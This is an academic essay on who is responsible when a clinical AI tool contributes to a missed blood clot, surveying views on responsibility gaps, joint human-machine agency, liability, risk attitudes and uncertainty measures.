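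*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a missed clot counts as twenty times as bad as a scan, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A man with an estimated 3% chance of a clot goes home without anyone considering whether he in particular should have a scan. If responsibility begins only when someone faces an open question and settles it, nobody seems to have been responsible in his case. Nobody avoided responsibility or passed it on, because nobody ever had a chance to take it.

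But someone chose the number twenty. If they had chosen thirty-five, the threshold would have been just under 2.9% and the man would have had his scan. Whoever chose the number settled a hard question for thousands of patients at once, and so absorbed far more uncertainty than a doctor who decides about one of them. Richter and Groth say that people often overlook this kind of responsibility, for how decisions get made. If the number was the firm's default setting and nobody at the hospital looked at it, the managers may still have to answer for that, since people can treat a failure to decide as a decision.

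Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that algorithmic governance changes the conditions of responsibility without eliminating it. That fits the hospital case better than Elden's claim does, though Elden's claim points to a real loss. Deciding on a threshold is not the same as deciding about this man, and Susienka would say that he was entitled to a decision about himself.

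### Blame or the division of work

Most of this describes how organisations divide their work, and sometimes it is not meant to do more. Henkel and Åkerstrøm Andersen say that a sociologist can study how people use the term "responsibility", and under what conditions, without defining what responsibility *should* be. Åkerstrøm Andersen's *The undecidability of decision* likewise treats decisions as communication so as not to reduce them to anyone's intentions. But resentment, as Strawson described it, depends largely on what the other person intended, so a theory that sets intentions aside is not enough by itself to work out whom to resent.

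Keshet and Véliz could therefore accept that the tool absorbs uncertainty and still deny that it is responsible in their sense. Floridi and Sanders call artificial agents accountable but not responsible, while Besio and colleagues call algorithms responsible but not accountable. They disagree less than their wording suggests, because both accounts allow a machine to contribute to a bad outcome without being a proper target of blame. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* instead uses "responsibility" for everyday praise and blame, and "accountability" for organised systems of rules and sanctions. Even Henkel and Åkerstrøm Andersen, who draw on Luhmann, use "responsibility" for what happens after something has gone wrong.

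The claim that people *cannot* make algorithms accountable is substantive and harder to defend within the theory. If accountability is whatever people assign after an error, and organisations can assign it to someone who had almost nothing to do with the decision, it is not obvious why they could not assign it to a machine. Henkel and Åkerstrøm Andersen report research suggesting that only modern society restricts social actors to human individuals. Some legal scholars already look beyond individuals. *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, by Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, considers treating a person and an algorithm together as one collective actor.

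Besio and colleagues could say that blaming a machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot pay, feel ashamed or lose its job. That is sensible, but it depends on what machines are like and what they can lose, which the sociological approach was supposed to leave aside. They could instead say only that organisations do not currently hold algorithms accountable. This is easier to defend, but it would stop being true if organisations began to do so.

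The theory can still help someone decide how much to blame the doctor, because it shows how an organisation can keep a person from knowing something without anyone deliberately hiding it. If the tool had printed "3%, based on 100 patients, recent travel not recorded", the doctor would have had much less excuse for not asking about the flight. If the firm had removed that line because doctors found it distracting, some of the blame should move from her to the people who removed it.

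## The view that people and machines can be responsible together

The colleague who says that the doctor and the tool were in it together may mean literally that the pair, rather than either one of them, decided to send the man home. People already talk this way about groups. A string quartet plays a piece that none of its members could play alone, and a jury can convict someone although no single juror has the power to. If a doctor and a program can form this kind of group, the group itself might doubt, decide and have to answer for the result. Asking how much of the decision belonged to the tool would then make as little sense as asking how much of a verdict belonged to one juror.

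### Associations of people and algorithms

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, develop a legal version of this idea. (Anna Beckers is not the Beckers who defined responsibility in symbols.) They adapt an example from the Panama Papers, a leak of documents that journalists searched for evidence of illegal tax practices. In their version, software labels and selects documents, journalists work closely with it, and a company is falsely accused as a result. The software worked as its makers intended, and the journalists checked its output carefully. Beckers and Teubner think that nobody could identify a wrongful act by either, and that the company would get no compensation under present law.

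They propose to solve this in two steps. The law would first attribute the wrongful act to the association of journalists and software, so the company would not have to show who contributed what. The law would then make the people and firms behind the association pay, since the association has no money of its own. The software's producer would usually pay first and could recover part of the sum from the others, depending on how much each benefits from the association and controls it.

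This rule applies only when the human and the machine work so closely together that nobody can attribute the decision to either one or trace the harm to a particular contribution. The victim must still prove that the joint decision caused the harm. If a person delegates a task to an algorithm, Beckers and Teubner would make the user liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. They would apply this to a broker whose automated trading system lost a Hong Kong investor over $20 million in 2018. If many algorithms interact without human involvement, as in the American stock market crash of May 2010, they would have the industry pay into a compensation fund.

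The clot case looks like delegation because we can say what each party did. The tool supplied the 3%, and the doctor accepted it and discharged the man. Suppose instead that they had exchanged forty messages, during which she stopped worrying about his pulse after the tool called it unremarkable, and the tool lowered its estimate after she described him as young and anxious. We could read every message in the log and still not know which ones had changed her mind. An engineer could rerun the tool with different wording to see how its estimate changed, but couldn't run the same test on the doctor.

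Beckers and Teubner (2022), in *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?*, the German version of their essay on human-algorithm hybrids, hold that nobody can identify individual responsibility in the joint decisions of people and algorithms, and that the association has properties of its own. The first claim does not establish the second. If two masked men shoot at a guard and one bullet kills him, the police may never learn who fired it, but it would be absurd to conclude that some third agent did. The difficulty of tracing the bullet is a good reason not to make the guard's widow trace it. Showing that the two men formed a new agent would require something more, such as a judgment that belongs to the pair and to neither man.

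Their rule also concerns liability rather than blame. They accept that a group may act unlawfully even if everyone in it behaved correctly. Under their rule, the widow could receive money from the firm and the hospital and still not know whether anyone deserved her resentment.

### Acting under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also thinks that machines rarely act alone, but he uses this to identify which people are responsible. He sorts agents by what they can do. Some only pursue a goal in response to their surroundings, while others also follow rules, perhaps under a supervisor who can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions and defend or change them. Nyholm compares self-driving cars to small children, who can follow rules under supervision but cannot yet argue about their reasons.

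A child who plays with toys while his parents watch is acting on his own. If a parent tells him to rake the leaves and makes sure he does it properly, Nyholm calls the raking a collaboration, even if the child does most of the work, because the parent set the goal and supervises. In another example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child carries the gun. Both take part in the robbery, but only the adult is responsible. Nyholm says the same about a self-driving car and the person who sits in it, ready to take over.

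For Nyholm, a machine can act together with people, but the responsibility falls on the people who start, supervise and manage what it does. It can be hard to say which people these are. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a man died that year in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

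Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who understands roughly how it works. In the clot case, these questions have different answers. The doctor could have ignored the figure, but the firm decided how cautious the tool would be. The hospital could compare the tool's estimates with what happened to hundreds of patients, whereas the doctor saw only one. If an agent issued discharges before anyone had looked at them, the person named as its supervisor might not actually be supervising it. Nyholm accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of a machine.

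Critics reply that supervision is not enough for collaboration. A police officer supervises a dog that searches for drugs and is responsible for how she uses it, but the dog need not have any idea of a joint investigation. Similarly, a self-driving car only has to reach the address. On this view, the tool is an instrument and also a simple kind of agent. Its makers have to test it and warn people about its faults, and its users have to take care. Much the same people are responsible as on Nyholm's account, but there is no need to show that the tool and the doctor acted together.

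### What acting together requires

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) tries to explain the difference between two people taking a walk together and two strangers adjusting to each other on a crowded pavement to avoid a collision. He treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, must not book a trip to Paris for the same days, and should not keep reconsidering the visit without new information.

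According to Bratman, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if these conditions hold:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. (This rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.) Bratman says that such intentions *interlock*.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to one another along the way.
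- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is out in the open between them. Philosophers often require *common knowledge*, which means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

These conditions do not include consciousness. Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning, so a machine might in principle have them. An AI agent that splits a goal into steps and drops conflicting steps has at least something like a plan.

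The tool in the clot case meets few of the conditions on this list. The doctor intended to use the tool to find out whether the man had a clot, but neither she nor the tool needed to intend that they find out together. Their intentions did not interlock either, since she would have been just as happy to take the figure from a printed chart. They did respond to each other, because the tool's output depended on what she typed and she changed her estimate in response. But their plans may not have fitted together. The firm may have assumed that doctors would scan anyone they were unsure about, while she assumed that a low figure made a scan unnecessary.

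If the tool had crashed, she would have carried on with the diagnosis, so her intention did not depend on the tool having one. Little was visible to both sides, either. She could not see whether the firm had instructed the tool not to ask questions, and the tool may have had no information that she was about to discharge the man.

Bratman's account also suggests a test. If I intend that we get to Boston, and I know you cannot manage your luggage, I am under rational pressure to help you, because your getting there is part of what I intend. An agent that intended that it and the doctor find the clot would be under similar pressure to ask about a missing travel history, or to object when she opened the discharge form. The tool neither asked nor objected. A hospital could test other systems by leaving out an important fact and seeing whether they ask for it.

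However, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together. The tool's failure to meet them does not prove that it and the doctor acted separately, since there may be other ways of acting together. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) also sets aside groups in which one member has authority over another, such as an orchestra with a conductor. A doctor who can overrule the tool is more like a conductor than a partner in a duet. Still, an account of orchestras would presumably require the players to intend that they all play the symphony.

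### The right to complain

Margaret Gilbert thinks that a set of personal intentions leaves out what partners owe each other. If two friends are walking to the next village and one turns back without a word, the other has a right to complain, though anyone may change a plan that is only their own. Gilbert concludes that a shared intention is a *joint commitment* to intend something as a body, rather than two interlocking personal plans, and that neither party can cancel it alone. People can make such a commitment in a few words. In an example from *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one person asks "Want to X?" and the other says "Sure", which entitles each to rebuke the other for not playing their part.

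Bratman agrees that partners often have such obligations, but thinks they come from promises and the like rather than from the shared intention itself. He doubts that people who are torturing someone together owe it to each other to continue. He also imagines a quartet of readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, who could play together while insisting that they have no obligations to one another.

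The doctor could type "Help me work out whether this man has a clot", and the tool might print "Of course, let's go through it together". She could still close the window halfway through without owing the tool an explanation, and she would have no reason to apologise if it printed a complaint, even though the exchange looks like a joint commitment. A complaint from her is harder to dismiss. "You should have asked me about the flight" sounds fair, and the tool would probably print that it agreed. But she is entitled to say this *to the tool* only if the tool can owe her something. Gilbert's account assumes that the parties can bind themselves, so it cannot show that the tool can. Keshet would deny that it can, and List would ask whether such criticism regularly changes what the tool does.

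Even if the tool were a full partner, this would not settle who had to answer to the widow. Two bank robbers who have agreed to stick together may each have a complaint if the other runs away, but their agreement doesn't determine what they owe the cashier. Two doctors who take on a case together owe each other help, but each also owes the patient care, and neither can excuse her own carelessness by saying she had a partner.

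### Averaging 10% and 3%

A hospital could easily give the doctor and the tool an estimate that belongs to neither of them. With equal weights, the average of 10% and 3% is 6.5%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The doctor's odds are 10 to 90 and the tool's are 3 to 97, so the pooled odds are

√(10/90 × 3/97) ≈ 0.0586,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.0586/1.0586, or about 5.5%. This is closer to the tool's figure because the method works with ratios, so that going from 3% to 6% counts about as much as going from 6% to 12%.

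Under the 5% threshold from the earlier example, the man would have had a scan with either pooled figure. In a sense, the pair would then have had a view of its own, which is the sort of thing Beckers and Teubner need.

But a pooling formula ignores the reasons behind the numbers. Suppose that the doctor and the tool started from the same base rate for breathless patients and then each found independent evidence. The right way to combine their estimates is then

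combined odds = (doctor's odds × tool's odds) / base-rate odds.

If the base rate was 15%, both estimates reflect reassuring evidence, and the combined probability is about 1.9%. If the base rate was 2%, both reflect worrying evidence, and the combined probability is about 14.4%. Both results fall outside the range between the two estimates, 3% to 10%. However, if the doctor and the tool both relied on the same chart, this formula would count the same evidence twice. The same two estimates could therefore justify sending the man home or scanning him at once, and the doctor would need to find out what the tool's estimate was based on before she could decide.

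An average also hides disagreement. Two doctors who both say 6.5% have the same average as one who says 12% and another who says 1%. In the second case, one doctor has probably noticed something the other missed, and it would be better to find out what it was than to average their estimates.

For similar reasons, averaging two parties' estimates doesn't mean that they share a doubt. A spreadsheet can average the estimates of two doctors who have never met, even if one has forgotten the patient and the other considers the matter closed. Suppose instead that two doctors disagree about a patient at a change of shift, and each treats the question as open and knows that the other does too. They agree to ask him about recent travel and repeat the blood test, and neither feels free to close the question without telling the other. If one discharges him anyway, the other has a right to complain.

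To share a doubt with the doctor in this way, the tool would have to keep the question open after giving its figure, take account of her doubt, and identify what would settle it. Engineers could build software that does much of this, for example by blocking the discharge until somebody enters a travel history. It would still be an open question whether such software was itself uncertain or only stored an unfinished task.

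### Exchanging confidence

A simpler step would be for the doctor and the tool to report their confidence along with their estimates. If she said that her 10% was a hunch, and the tool's report showed that its 3% came from ten thousand similar patients, the hospital might give the tool's figure four times as much weight. The pooled estimate would then be 4.4%, below the threshold, so the man would go home.

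Sharing how confident each party is improves decisions only if the more confident party is usually more accurate. Even data from ten thousand patients can be misleading about a man who has just got off a plane if nobody recorded whether those patients had recently flown.

The order of the estimates also matters. If the doctor saw the tool's 3% first, she might say 4%, and an average of 3.5% would count the tool's estimate almost twice. In the actual case, she gave up her 10%, so she had no separate estimate to pool with the tool's. The hospital could avoid this by recording her estimate before showing her the tool's.

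A good experiment would compare doctors alone, the tool alone, doctors who see the tool's figure, and doctors who also exchange confidence levels with it. The exchange is useful only if the pair is more accurate than both the doctor alone and the tool alone, since doctors might do better with the tool than without it but still do worse than the tool by itself. The experiment would measure only accuracy, so even a very accurate pair might not be responsible together.

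### Whose attitude to risk

The doctor and the firm may also differ about how much risk to take, even if they agree on the probability. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, assumes that a machine is not responsible and acts as a proxy for people. Her *moral proxy problem* is that it is often unclear which people the machine acts for. It could act for a *low-level* agent, such as its user or the kind of person it replaces, or for a *high-level* agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls the behavior of many machines.

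In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral machine would choose it. Thoma thinks that many people would prefer to save one for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. The preference seems even more reasonable if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the second option would still save slightly more people on average (1.02).

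Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred independent choices of this kind at once, each with a 50% chance that the gamble succeeds. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always gambling would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain option would be unreasonable for the designer. A machine that acts for an individual coordinator may therefore need to be cautious where one that acts for the designer should gamble. Thoma points out that engineers usually aim to build systems that maximise the expected value of some objective, which in effect adopts the designer's attitude to risk without much discussion.

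The same thing can happen with scans. Suppose a scan counts as a loss of one unit and a missed clot as a loss of twenty. Sending home a patient with a 3% chance of a clot then means an average loss of 0.6 units. A cautious doctor might still order the scan, accepting a certain loss of one unit to avoid a small chance of losing twenty. But a firm whose tool advises on 100,000 such patients would expect to lose about 60,000 units if they were all sent home and 100,000 if they were all scanned. If the 3% is right and the cases are independent, sending them all home will almost certainly lead to between 2,800 and 3,200 missed clots, so the firm faces very little uncertainty about its total loss.

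Those are large assumptions to make about many copies of one model. If the true figure is 6% because the tool's questions leave out flights, its estimate is wrong for all 100,000 patients, and sending them home loses about 120,000 units. Adding more patients does not average out a mistake that affects all of them. The firm therefore has a reason to be cautious that does not arise in Thoma's examples, where the probabilities are known.

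Thoma argues that the difference in perspective creates a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. If the tool follows the firm's attitude to risk, it seems unfair to blame the doctor for a risk she would not have taken, especially since she met the patient and will remember him. If designers build cautious machines to suit individual users, it seems unfair to blame the designers when the total results are worse. A setting that let each doctor choose her level of caution would respect reasonable disagreement, but overall results for patients would still be worse.

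The man who bore the risk is neither the user nor the designer. Thoma mentions the principle that anyone choosing on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Applying it would probably have got the man his scan, but a hospital that applied it to everyone would have fewer scans left for patients who needed them more.

The doctor is treated less unfairly if she knows the tool's policy and can depart from it. If she had seen on the screen that the advice was meant to produce the best total result for all patients, she could have decided whether to accept it for this one. She would then have to answer for that decision, and the firm for the policy. But if an AI agent issues the discharge itself, nobody at the bedside has the chance to refuse.

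## The view that responsibility stays with people

Most philosophers who have considered the matter think that one or more people are always responsible for what a machine does. They then have to say which people are responsible, and for what. In the clot case, the many candidates include the doctor, the hospital's managers and the engineers at the firm. But each of them can say that they had no reason to expect a mistake about this particular man, and if they are all right, perhaps nobody is responsible.

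### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its name. He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals tell the user what to expect and so pass control from the maker to the user. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house while using one properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this pattern:

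1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, or store what they have learned in a form that nobody can read. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict or control what they do in a particular case.
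3. It is therefore unjust to hold the maker or the user responsible for those actions.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept that, under its traditional rules, nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias thinks that giving up machines that learn is unrealistic. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so its mistakes are part of how it works, not a manufacturing fault. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have foreseen this wait.

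The tool in the clot case is less of a problem than the lift if the firm fixed its parameters before the hospital installed it. Nobody can tell from its parameters how the tool treats people who have just come off a long flight, but the firm could have tested the finished tool on the records of a thousand such people. A lift that is still learning, by contrast, may behave differently by the time the test is over. No set of tests covers everything, so some of Matthias's worry remains.

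Matthias argues that having an expert check each result, an obvious remedy, won't always work because some machines exist to make up for the lack of an expert. His example is a system for finding lung cancer cells, meant for places without an experienced pathologist, which would be pointless if every result needed one. Other machines have better information than their supervisors, or work too fast for them to check. The emergency department did have an expert, but a doctor who had to repeat all of the tool's work would gain little by using it.

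### Wanting someone to punish

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the question of who should pay for a harm from the question of who deserves punishment. He thinks the law can settle the first by making someone pay without proof of fault, or by setting up a public fund. The second is harder because people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Robots will cause more and more harm, but usually neither they nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*.

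As evidence for the desire to punish, he cites findings that all human societies punish, that people in experiments will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and that the punishments they choose depend more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. People may also want to punish machines. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

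Danaher thinks people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. If the doctor was merely careless in not asking about the flight, she might owe the widow an apology, but she would not deserve retribution. The same is probably true of the engineers. The widow could therefore want someone punished when nobody deserves it.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by challenging the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. A debunking argument tries to show that we would have an intuition whether or not it was true, so having it is no evidence that it is true. Even if the argument succeeds, the widow will be just as angry, and a hospital that wanted to calm her might be tempted to blame the doctor.

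### Taking a risk without control

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects Matthias's first step. A man who knows that he has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car. They cannot predict the particular accident, but they know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

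On this reply, the doctor is responsible in the clot case, having sent the man home despite knowing that any such tool sometimes misses a clot. Matthias anticipated a similar reply and objected that statistics about a machine's performance don't guarantee against errors, and so don't answer the question of responsibility. That seems mistaken, because people often take responsibility for gambles without any guarantee. Someone who has an accident because they drove home on worn tyres is still to blame, even if such tyres usually hold.

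The chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the tool gave lower figures whenever a patient's notes mentioned a dog. The doctor could foresee a missed clot, but not one missed for this reason. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, there will be few gaps. But she may then be responsible only for taking a small risk that most good doctors would have taken.

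### Kiener on having too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, in the sense of people who are answerable. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. She can be answerable without having done anything wrong.

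Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If a father cannot take his children to the beach today, he should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, but he can tell the parents what happened and assure them that he took care. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment the driver made.

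On Kiener's account, many people are answerable for the death in the clot case. The doctor, the engineers, the testers and the managers who bought the tool all contributed to it, and all had some duty to guard against missed diagnoses. Each owes the widow an explanation of what they did, and this obligation is no weaker because others share it. A senior colleague who would have approved the discharge if anyone had asked her is not answerable on this ground, because she did not contribute. The tool did contribute, but it is answerable only if it can have duties.

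Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because nobody can question all these people, and questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If the tool's errors contributed to hundreds of deaths, an engineer could spend years answering to the families.

Kiener (2022) suggests a solution in an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* He asks whether people can take responsibility simply by saying so, much as they give permission by consenting. He argues that they can make themselves *answerable*, either before or after the harm, but he rejects a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. In the later paper he adds that others can question someone who has made herself answerable without unfairly singling her out. The hospital's medical director, for example, could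 invite the widow's questions and explain why the hospital bought the tool and how it was tested.

This would be valuable, but the comparison with consent suggests a limit. Consent given under threat does not count. If the software made the doctor tick "I accept responsibility for this decision" before every discharge, and she would lose her job if she refused, the tick would do little to settle whether she is responsible.

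Matthias says that calling someone responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain herself or that others may rightly resent her. Kiener identifies people who owe explanations. He asks why anyone would still need blame if there were a fair practice of giving them, though he allows blame when the explanations reveal a fault. His view has some merit, because a good explanation often makes resentment go away. But Danaher's evidence suggests that some people will want more than an explanation, and Kiener has to say that they are not owed it.

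### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there cannot be a reason to do something impossible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone.

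This shows at most that nothing fits their definition. Matthias said only that nobody in his cases had enough control to deserve blame, and that our usual practices have no just way of dealing with this. He did not say that blame was fitting. Someone can also *seem* to deserve blame when nobody does.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks better explain why AI can seem to leave nobody responsible. In their view, people forget that a terrible event may be nobody's fault. People also overlook indirect blame, such as the blame due to someone who sabotages a car that another person later crashes. And they ask how much we would blame an adult who did what the machine did, when a small child would be a better comparison.

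They propose to talk about *control gaps* instead. They use "moral control" to mean the responsiveness to moral reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Such an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The people who design, make and regulate it have a duty to prevent this. They can turn the machine into a moral agent, give its operators real control over it, build in safety barriers, or restrict where it may work.

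The firm could have added a safety barrier by making the tool refuse to give a figure until someone had entered the patient's recent travel. If leaving this out made the risk unacceptable, the people at the firm who were at fault were to blame before the man arrived, and are now indirectly to blame for his death. The doctor would have an excuse if she could not have known what the tool left out, although she could still have asked about the flight herself. If the risk was acceptable, nobody is to blame, as when a careful driver causes an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Blame therefore depends largely on how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be determined from the definition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say only that the limit may be lower for machines than for people.

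They also answer the fear that companies will use machines to escape blame. A company that set out to do this would be to blame for arranging it. But a company can deserve blame without ever having to face it. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on the big technology firms and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Whether a gap would be bad

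The handbook chapter also argues that even if there were a responsibility gap, it would not necessarily be a moral problem. Holding people responsible helps prevent further wrongs and affirms that the victim mattered. But a programmer may be able to stop a machine from repeating its mistake without anyone being punished, and a funeral also affirms that the person who died mattered.

The point about prevention is sound as far as it goes, since a new question about travel would protect the next passenger whether or not anyone took the blame. The funeral is a weaker substitute. It shows that the man mattered, but not that anyone wronged him, since we also hold funerals for people who die peacefully at ninety. Still, if nobody wronged him, there is no wrong to acknowledge, and the widow has not been denied anything she was owed. It would be much worse if people wrongly believed there was a responsibility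 gap and stopped looking for whoever was at fault.

### Who vouches for the 3%

The tool affected the patient only by giving the doctor a figure, which she believed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines cannot be responsible, they cannot assert anything either. Their argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not grasped what she is saying. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things is at most a measuring instrument.

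On this view, the tool's figure can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for it. The firm might vouch for the tool's general accuracy, and the head of the emergency department might do so after comparing a year's estimates with the patients' outcomes. Neither would have to explain how the tool works, provided colleagues had good reason to trust their judgment. If the doctor wrote "clot unlikely" in the notes, she vouched for that claim herself, and citing the AI might explain her mistake but would not justify what she wrote.

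This reply names several people, each for a different claim. It also shows what may have gone wrong, which is that nobody had vouched for the tool's estimates about people who had just taken a long flight. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we can treat people unjustly by holding them to claims they never made or could not have stood behind.

Sparrow and Flenady go too far in saying that a machine's assertions do not in themselves provide any reason for belief. Someone who finds an old thermometer in an abandoned house can check it against her own and then learn the temperature from it, although nobody has vouched for it. They agree that she can draw this conclusion, but hold her responsible for drawing it. That is a sensible view of who must answer if the belief is false, and we can accept it while still treating the reading as evidence.

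One of their supporting points has also become weaker. They note that ChatGPT can say what "red" implies but cannot stop at a red light. An AI agent that writes that a patient needs a blood test can now request one. This is a little closer to backing up its words, though it does not show that the agent can answer for them.

### The nearest person

The doctor appears in almost all of these replies and is the easiest person to find. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) analyses several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people may misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator,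 according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

Suppose the doctor had four minutes for each patient, and the hospital required written reasons from anyone who ordered a scan against the tool's advice. The decision would still officially be hers. Investigators would find her signature on the discharge form, but they might find no record of who approved leaving out a question about travel.

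This is a serious objection to the handbook chapter, which calls the user "the most obvious culprit". The man with epilepsy could have taken a bus, but the doctor may have had no practical way to refuse the tool. Kiener names more people, yet his dilemma suggests that in practice the hospital will question whoever is closest. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do better because they also consider the people who built and supplied the system. Even so, a hospital could misuse their proposal for greater operator control by just adding another person to sign the form. The proposal actually requires operators to understand how the system works and how to influence it, which takes training and time.

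Elish's objection does not show that responsibility ever leaves people. If it is a mistake to put all the blame on the doctor, there must be a more accurate way to assign it, which may well include the managers who gave her four minutes. But anyone who says that a human is always responsible should check that the human they have in mind could have done something about it.

### What strict liability would concede

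One way to ensure that someone always answers for a machine is to drop the requirement of fault. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. This might be a good law, but it would not refute Matthias, because it makes a difference only when nobody can show fault, and it determines who must pay without showing that anyone deserves blame. Danaher can accept strict liability and still say that there is a retribution gap.

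Strict liability also doesn't have to fall on people. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and society as a whole bears the cost. A company or an insurance fund could likewise pay a victim's widow, and in principle a machine could too, if the law allowed it to own money. Someone who needs strict liability to show that responsibility stays with people has therefore changed the claim to one about who should pay.

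Kiener concedes less. He holds that a firm that proves it took care is clear of blame, but its staff still owe the widow an answer. He must accept that sometimes all the answers will be good and nobody will be to blame. The clot case is probably different, because asking a breathless man about recent travel is such an ordinary precaution that someone was likely at fault for leaving it out.

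## Whether AI systems are uncertain or only compute uncertainty

The tool's 3% doesn't show that the tool has doubts, because a printed table of past cases can contain the same figure, and nobody thinks the table is uncertain about a patient. If an AI system can have doubts of its own, it must do something the table does not. To identify that difference, we first need to know what a system does when it computes uncertainty.

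### What the numbers measure

Many AI systems output a probability for each possible answer. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures how spread out they are, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0 if one is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if each has a probability of 50%. The doctor's 10% has an entropy of about 0.47 bits and the tool's 3% about 0.19 bits, so by this measure her uncertainty fell by more than half when she accepted the tool's figure.

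Entropy does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however much they know about the coin, whereas a model may make an uncertain prediction about a patient only because its training data included few people like him. Engineers call uncertainty from noise in the world *aleatoric* and uncertainty from limits in what the model has learned *epistemic*. One way to separate the two is to train several models for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ.

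Suppose one model gives a man a 90% chance of a clot and another gives him 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. But each model's own answer has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. If both models had given him 50%, the average and its entropy would have been the same, but none of the entropy would have come from disagreement. In general,

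entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement.

As with pooled estimates, a doctor who saw only the average could not tell these situations apart. Measuring disagreement also fails to detect gaps that the models share. If both were trained on records without travel histories, they could both estimate 50% and be wrong about people who have just taken a long flight.

A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 3% of the patients it gives a 3% chance of a clot have one. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bands and compare the average probability in each band with the proportion that came true. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. A calibrated system can still be useless. If 3% of breathless patients have a clot, a tool that gave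 every one of them a 3% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide whom to scan.

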